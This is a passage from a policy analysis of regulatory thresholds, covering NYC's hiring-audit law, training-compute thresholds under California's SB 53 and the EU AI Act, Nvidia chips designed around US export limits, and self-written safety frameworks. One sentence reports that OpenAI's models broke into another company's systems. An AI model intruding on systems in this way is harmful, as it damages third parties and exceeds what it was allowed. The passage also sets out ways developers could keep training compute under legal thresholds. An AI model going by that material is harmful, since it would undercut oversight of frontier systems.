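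The rule's definition of "substantially assist" has not changed, however, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no plan to amend it. The City of New York's new *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties. More inspectors could uncover hidden audits and false claims of exemption, but they could do little about an employer that really does give a score 40% of the weight.

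The law has made some information public and has led at least one company to stop using automated hiring tools in the city. Nobody knows whether it has reduced discrimination. Hiring at the company that stopped may not have become fairer, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

### What the case suggests about AI developers

Local Law 144 regulates the companies that use hiring tools, not those that build them. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over local employers but not over software vendors based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the model or its training data. An AI developer has both, so it could arrange a serious audit more easily and would have less excuse for a poor one.

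The laws on frontier AI also leave less room for interpretation about whom they cover. California's law is triggered by the amount of compute used to train a model, so a developer can't avoid it by giving the model less weight in a decision. There are far fewer frontier developers than employers in New York City, so a regulator could question every developer. The low rate of published audits in New York is therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers would comply with a safety law.

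Local Law 144 is weak because its scope depends on facts that only the company knows. AI laws that apply only when software plays a large enough part in a decision have the same weakness. Workday's proposal to cover only systems that are a "controlling" factor would create a similar exemption. Compute is easier to define, but outsiders can't observe it directly, so a developer that says nothing may be below the threshold or ignoring the law.

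Wright and colleagues would narrow the employer's discretion by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some tools that have little influence on hiring, and would remove one reason for employers to rely less on these tools. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a covered tool. This wouldn't catch an employer that wrongly considered itself exempt unless companies claiming an exemption also had to file their reasons. New York's RAISE Act already requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate in the state. Few companies can train such models, so a missing statement should be much easier to notice than a missing hiring audit.

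## Training-compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

An AI developer has less room than a New York employer to decide that a safety law doesn't apply to it, because the law applies once training compute passes a set threshold. But the developer also knows how much training it can do before reaching that threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to make a model more capable without adding as much to the compute that the law counts. California and the European Commission have since closed some of these gaps.

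### Why lawmakers use compute

Compute thresholds are based on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, data and parameters. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, including dangerous things that nobody has tested yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy", but the Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure.

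One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, reach 10^26 operations in about 117 days. An outsider would find the total harder to check. If they knew the number of chips and the dates, but only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their peak speed, they could only narrow the total to between 6 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

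### How the thresholds differ

The EU presumes that a model above its training threshold of 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts. It can then argue that its model lacks these capabilities, but not that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential.

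California's SB 53 has no such procedure. Whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model depends only on whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs or how dangerous it is. The $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, then determines how much the developer has to do.

Other proposals set spending thresholds. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and a model had to meet both to be covered.

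Spending can be harder to measure than compute. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) gives the example of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. It estimates that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the figure would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the related research and development at both companies. A spending threshold needs detailed accounting rules for which of these costs count.

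### The four gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote mainly about the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines came after their paper.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The executive order did not say whether compute used for fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. A developer could have stopped its main training run just below the threshold, continued training under the name of fine-tuning, and argued that the model was still exempt.

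Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They did not want all fine-tuning counted because it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. To set the cutoff, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would reliably improve a model in general. Using data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, they calculated that a 2% reduction in prediction error is statistically significant and takes about 14.4% more compute.

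SB 53 is stricter because, according to AGORA, its total includes all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material modifications by the developer. The Commission also counts a developer's own fine-tuning. Counting such training avoids a weakness in the 15% rule, which would ignore small but very effective amounts of training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

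**Reusing existing models** lets a new model benefit from compute that a developer spent on an older one. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model and can approach the teacher's abilities with much less training. Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use earlier models to speed up reinforcement learning, and the new model can surpass its teacher.

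Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, which is near the top of the range of savings. In one set of language-model experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. They caution that the experiments behind their estimates for reuse and the other techniques were not designed to measure such savings.

A company could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private, and sell a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. They also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for models made by reuse, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The tenfold reduction would be imprecise, since it assumes the maximum saving in every case and would also cover students of weak teachers.

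The Commission chose not to count the compute used to train the teacher model. It does count the compute the teacher uses to generate training data, including data the developer discards, unless the data are public. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 9 × 10^24 operations on private data that took 2 × 10^24 to generate. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk. If the developer published the data, the total for the same student would fall to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply.

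SB 53 covers an unreleased teacher model better than the student trained from it. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to release the model. If the company is large, its safety framework must cover the risks of using the teacher internally. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a frontier model, so the company could sell the student without publishing a report.

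**Model expansion** means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and training it further. The larger model learns faster than one built from scratch because part of it has already been trained. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20% to 76%. With a saving of 50%, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to match a model that would otherwise take 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings, and a tenth of those figures in the EU.

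Both SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines now count the original training along with the later training, so a developer can't stay exempt by keeping each stage below the threshold. Neither adjusts the total for efficiency, so an expanded model that took 5 × 10^25 operations in all counts as 5 × 10^25, even if it performs like a model trained with twice as many. But any better training method improves performance for the same amount of compute, and it isn't clear why expansion alone should have a lower threshold.

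**Computation at the time of use**, or inference, can improve a model's answers without changing its parameters. A developer can have the model try a problem many times and select the best attempt, or let it reason for longer. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. More generally, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute, and possibly more in mathematics and coding.

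One proposal is to convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 to answer a request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, regulators would treat the model as if it had been trained with about 10^26 operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this strategy may not appeal to developers, because it makes every request more expensive. They also expect it to be hard to police in mathematics and coding, where regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Customers can often choose how long a model works on a task, so the same model could be below the threshold in a cheap chatbot and above it in an expensive research tool. Regulators would therefore have to monitor how people use a model as well as how a company trained it.

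### A model just under 10^26

Suppose company A trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in California and the EU. Someone then improves it with more training. The table compares four possibilities.

| What happens next | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Not a frontier model | A already has systemic-risk duties, because the model is over 10^25 |
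| A adds 10^25 operations | Total of 1.05 × 10^26, so A is a frontier developer | Still the same model, and A's duties continue |
| Company B adds 10^25 | Total of 1.05 × 10^26, but B's status is unclear | B added 10.5% of the original compute and has no new duties as a model provider |
| Company B adds 4 × 10^25 | Total of 1.35 × 10^26, but B's status is unclear | B added 42% and takes on systemic-risk duties |

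Both sets of rules count the extra training when the original developer does it. A's addition would not have counted under the 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, so the model would have stayed below 10^26.

When another company does the work, the European Commission generally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this level.

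SB 53 is harder to apply to company B. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for both the original training and later modifications, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If only B's own compute counts, neither company is a frontier developer, even though together they have made a frontier model. If A's compute also counts toward B's total, a small company could become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another company's model. The first reading seems more likely, since the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

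On that reading, a company might try to stay exempt by having a subsidiary do the second stage of training. The statute combines affiliates' revenue for the revenue test but has no similar wording for compute. A court might still treat the two stages as one project.

Measurement error also matters near a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

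### Possible and observed gaming

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but don't identify any developer that has used these techniques to avoid a threshold. Showing that a developer had done so would require evidence that it changed its training because of the law. A low compute figure isn't enough, because a developer may also use less compute to save money.

Developers were already pursuing such savings before the AI Act came into force. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in spring 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that a Cohere model outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. He also mentioned rumours that OpenAI had shrunk its models by 80% to 90% since releasing them.

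Meta reported that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the research group Epoch AI listed about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26. Epoch later estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

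Epoch also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It attributed the drop to a commercial reason, the better returns OpenAI was getting from the later stages of training. A regulator that looked only at total compute could have mistaken the drop for an attempt to avoid a threshold.

Economists often look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many cases fall just below a legal limit. That would be difficult here, because there are few frontier developers and outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26. Avoidance is much easier to see under US export controls, because chip specifications are public.

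At a hearing on 10 August 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's "thresholds" when the law passed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, though her remark could be mistaken for evidence that developers were staying below the compute threshold. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, describes both kinds of threshold.

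Mission Local's interpretation is probably right. At the same hearing, a state official said a recent security breach involving OpenAI had not met the reporting threshold. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 also suggests that at least one company had passed 10^26 operations before the law was signed.

### Whether compute should be the trigger

Ball's main objection is that compute is a cost. Regulators can apply stricter rules to banks above a certain size because banks generally want to grow. But AI developers want to get the same results with less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

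Even if nobody tries to avoid it, a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation says efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model that had taken 10^26 four years earlier.

Ball argues that this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities without being covered. If they leave it where it is, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under the law. He preferred to adapt existing laws and develop technical standards for safety and testing, but accepted that reporting duties could use compute thresholds. His objection is therefore weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, than against SB 1047.

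*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published later in 2024 in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends compute as a first filter. It argues that dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators should require tests of those models and restrict them only if the tests find a danger. Without a filter, every startup might have to pay for expensive tests. The number of users and the harm a model has caused are poor substitutes, because regulators can measure them only after release. The article suggests that lawmakers could account for newer techniques by also counting inference compute or covering models with similar capabilities.

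This is a good argument for using compute to detect a new danger, but a less convincing one for using it to control the danger afterwards, when smaller models begin to catch up. Transformer sets aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, the choice Ball considers impossible to get right.

A compute threshold used as a filter also needs a second stage, in which a regulator can review individual models. The EU has one, since the Commission can exempt a model trained with more than 10^25 operations or designate one trained with less. But it judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day. As those improve, a new model could fall outside the category even if it was as dangerous as one the Commission covered a few years earlier. California has no such review of individual models, so it can't add a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

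Appenzeller and Perault want lawmakers to base thresholds on revenue instead of training compute. Companies with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, and they rarely want to earn less, so a revenue test avoids Ball's main objection. But Appenzeller and Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit if the law exempted those startups. One proposal they discuss favourably, from a Texas legislator, set the threshold at $100 billion, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

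Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A startup can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Even if that model took more than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 would not require the startup to have a safety framework.

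## US chip export controls: products designed to fit just inside the limit

Training compute comes from chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. These controls serve national security and don't depend on whether any AI model is safe. They are useful here because, several times, the government has set a technical limit, the chip company Nvidia has designed a product to fit just inside it, and the government has then changed the limit.

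### The first limit and the A800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, required a licence for any chip going to China that met both of these tests:

- **Processing power:** the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, is 4,800 or more.
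- **Interconnect speed:** the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The bureau would refuse most applications for export licenses. The first test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second test measures how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and the chips spend more time waiting if the connections are slow.

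The rule required a licence only for chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that failed one. Its A100 chip scored 4,992 for processing power and had a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a Chinese version of the H100, its next and much faster chip. This version, the H800, scored about 15,800 for processing power, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia cut its connection speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

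Nvidia could respond this quickly partly because the government had already told it by letter, in August 2022, that the A100 and H100 would need licences.

The A800 was not clearly avoision. A limit implies that products below it are acceptable, and slower connections did make the chip worse for building supercomputers, one of the bureau's main concerns. But the bureau later concluded that the rule was too permissive. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

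### The second limit and the H20

The bureau published its amendment, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in October 2023. The amendment dropped interconnect speed as a test, as the National Law Review explains. The bureau kept the 4,800 limit on processing power, now called "total processing performance", and added a test of "performance density", which is roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the density test was meant to prevent workarounds such as combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

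The new rule listed four combinations of the two numbers. A data-centre chip that met any of them needed a licence or, in the two less powerful categories, a notification that gave the bureau 25 days to object. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met none of them, with a total processing performance of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Why the H20 was outside |
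|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Too little processing power |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Processing power too low by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Density too low by about 0.3 |

To stay within the limit, Nvidia cut the H20's speed on 16-bit numbers to 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. A training run limited by processing speed would therefore take about 6.7 times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s. But the new rule no longer counted interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore the full 900-gigabyte-per-second connections. The rule didn't count memory speed either, and the H20 could read 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

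Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to produce each token for a single user. The H100 can do this about 48 times per second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20, the restricted version, is up to 19% faster at this task. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then do more calculations each time it reads the parameters.

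The H20 became more useful for advanced AI after Nvidia designed it, even though the 2023 limits it complied with hadn't changed. From late 2024, developers released "reasoning" models, which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Producing that text requires a lot of memory bandwidth, which is one of the H20's strengths.

Nvidia also adapted its top gaming card. The original scored about 5,300, and the version for China scored about 4,700.

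### From a licence requirement to approved sales

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI work, she would control it the next day. The government took 16 months to restrict the H20. On 9 April 2025, under President Trump, it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. The requirement targeted the properties that Nvidia had kept in the H20. According to Nvidia's filing, it also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

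Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the H20 as a product line that Nvidia "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs". Nvidia eventually recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

Some uses of the H20 may already have been illegal. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that Tencent very likely breached a separate control on supercomputers by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model. That control depends on how the buyer uses the chips, so Nvidia couldn't have designed a chip to get around it entirely.

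About three months after stopping H20 sales, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Fortune (2025) describes the reversal as part of a trade truce.

In January 2026 the government went further and set conditions for licensing more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, which is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included independent laboratory tests of every shipment before it left the United States, customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and a list of remote users from China and several other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that routing the chips through the United States also let the government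 collect a 25% tariff.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their American-licensed allowances outside mainland China.

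Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, the company said it was no longer shipping them.

Case-by-case licensing gives chip designers no fixed number to aim for, so it works more like a standard than a rule. But it relies on careful reviews. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, says the Commerce Department approved H200 server assembly by a Beijing company that had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm.

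### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies could also use powerful chips without importing them, by having a foreign subsidiary buy them or by renting computing power from a data centre abroad.

The 2023 amendment required a licence for companies outside China if they or their ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop these companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training AI models.

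In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Some exporters could no longer tell whether the older rule for subsidiaries still applied. On 31 May 2026, a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it did. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the policy change had created.

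Ownership rules can also create thresholds. In September 2025 the bureau extended its blacklist to companies at least 50% owned by blacklisted ones, so one that was 49% owned was not automatically covered. That November, the bureau suspended this rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

Renting chips through the cloud remained possible for much longer. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to cover remote access, told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill, but the Bureau of Industry and Security acted first. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows it will provide "significant"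 computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The bureau called this "a logical extension of existing controls".

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule treats computing power as significant above a combined total processing performance of 12 million. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. At half their peak speed, they would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than eight years to perform 10^26.

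A data-centre operator might try to stay below the limit by dividing Chinese customers' work among several sites. The rule counts linked sites together, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers. Unlinked sites are poorly suited to a single large training run, but each could still run its own copy of a model to answer users' questions. The limit is therefore probably more effective against training than against everyday use.

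The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies use to choose posts. A customer could break the rule by claiming this exemption and then using the chips to train a language model, and the data centre would have to detect this.

### Smuggling

Smuggling breaches the controls, so it is evasion and not avoision. Redrafting the technical limits does little to stop smuggling, and may make it more profitable by banning more of the chips that Chinese buyers want.

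In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the trade. The Financial Times later reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20.

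The November 2026 rule is meant to make smuggling harder. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely transit points. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Tang reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also operates in a legal market, renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

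### The effect on Chinese developers

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without the controls, so estimates of the effect are indirect. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total. The controls may explain part of the American lead, but American companies were also spending far more on data centres.

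Chinese developers give different accounts of how much the controls limit them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less compute. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had stockpiled enough chips to train several more generations of models. The controls may have affected large companies that could afford to buy early much less than small ones. Executives also have reasons to reassure investors, and a developer may prefer to blame a weaker model on a lack of chips.

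Some critics argue that the controls encouraged Chinese developers to become more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to reduce traffic over the chips' slower connections. This shows that the controls influenced its engineering, though developers everywhere want to use less compute. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so competitors with more chips could use them too. V3 is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without advanced American chips, because it was trained on them.

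The other argument is that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia argued this in 2025, when it had billions of dollars in sales at stake. James reports that by August 2026 domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market and the H200 had arrived too late. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, and its own 2026 import limits also protected domestic producers. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of third-quarter sales suggests that domestic chips had not replaced American ones for every buyer.

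The controls will have backfired only if China ends up with more computing power for military use than it would have had if Nvidia had kept selling freely. That could still happen if the controls lead Chinese chipmakers to catch up sooner. The evidence so far fits the view that the controls made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but that leakage reduced their effect.

### How quickly the gaps closed

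The table measures each gap from the rule that left it open to the first measure that closed it.

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| Purchases by foreign subsidiaries | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| Slower chips with fast memory (H20) | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 months |
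| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

The amendments did end sales of the A800 and H800. The government closed the H20 gap for only about three months before allowing sales again, and the H200 licences then opened a larger one. The administration reversed course because it had decided that selling some advanced chips was worth the risk, not because of a drafting error.

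Nvidia took about a month to announce the A800, and the government took a year to restrict it. AI systems that search legal texts for loopholes could widen that gap. The government acted fastest when it wrote directly to Nvidia, as it did about the H20. In October 2023 it also used a letter to apply the new limits to Nvidia's data-centre chips immediately, before the official start date in November. Such letters are practical when a few companies make nearly all the products that matter.

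In 2023 the bureau rejected a suggestion that it should have given companies more time to prepare for the original rule. It said a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and equipment for making chips. The gaps in the rules gave buyers much longer than six months to buy the chips themselves. In 2025 Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks or so before the licence requirement, more than $60 million a day.

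Closing a gap also does not affect chips already sold. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the government ended sales of the H800 chips it was trained on.

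## California's SB 53: holding companies to safety plans they write themselves

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer writes many of its own limits, whereas the US government wrote the limits that Nvidia designed its chips around. The developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it will do about them, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The statute leaves most of the details to the company, including which tests to run and how much risk is too much.

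A company must follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also must not mislead the public about whether it is complying.

The law therefore directly makes companies more transparent, but it makes them more careful only if they promise something worth doing. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

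### Why a developer might promise less

A company can run a safety test without promising to. Promising adds a legal risk if the company later skips the test, and a precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect what a company writes. Suppose a precise promise, such as four weeks of outside testing before every release, earns the company $5 million in customers' trust, while a vague promise to use outside testers "where appropriate" earns $4 million. There is a 20% chance that the company will later be in a hurry, and keeping either promise would then cost it $30 million in delays. The company will keep or break its promise, whichever costs less. The state can always prove that the company broke the precise promise, but has only a 10% chance of proving that it broke the vague one.

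| Penalty | Value of the precise promise | Value of the vague promise | What the company does in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4.8 million | $3.98 million | Breaks either promise |
| $20 million | $1 million | $3.6 million | Breaks either promise |
| $100 million | −$1 million | $2 million | Keeps the precise promise, breaks the vague one |

With a penalty of $1 million, the company prefers the precise promise, partly because breaking it costs so little. If the penalty exceeds about $5.6 million, the company prefers the vague promise. A penalty large enough to make the company keep a precise promise would therefore also lead it to make a vague one instead. Raising the fines in a law like SB 53 could backfire unless lawmakers also specified some of what a framework must promise.

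With lawsuits and bad publicity added to SB 53's small fines, the real penalty may already be high enough to make vagueness attractive.

Other pressures favour stronger promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that AI companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Businesses that build products on a model may also inherit some of its risks, so they have reason to prefer a supplier with a clear plan. And when one company makes a detailed promise, its competitors find it harder to claim that such promises are impractical. But several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so the whole industry could lower its standards together.

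A company that wants to do more on safety without falling behind can ask lawmakers to impose the same rules on its competitors. In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI may have made it partly to repair its reputation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could burden smaller competitors and still be necessary.

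### What companies had promised

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also compare a young industry with much older ones, so a low score doesn't mean that a company was careless. It may be fairer to compare each company with the best that AI companies had already managed. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

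All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers beyond a fixed list of risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

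Discretionary wording is the biggest weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. But these phrases were in the frameworks before California could fine anyone, so SB 53's penalties don't explain them. Companies had other reasons to avoid firm commitments, including uncertainty about which safeguards would work.

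### How companies revised their promises

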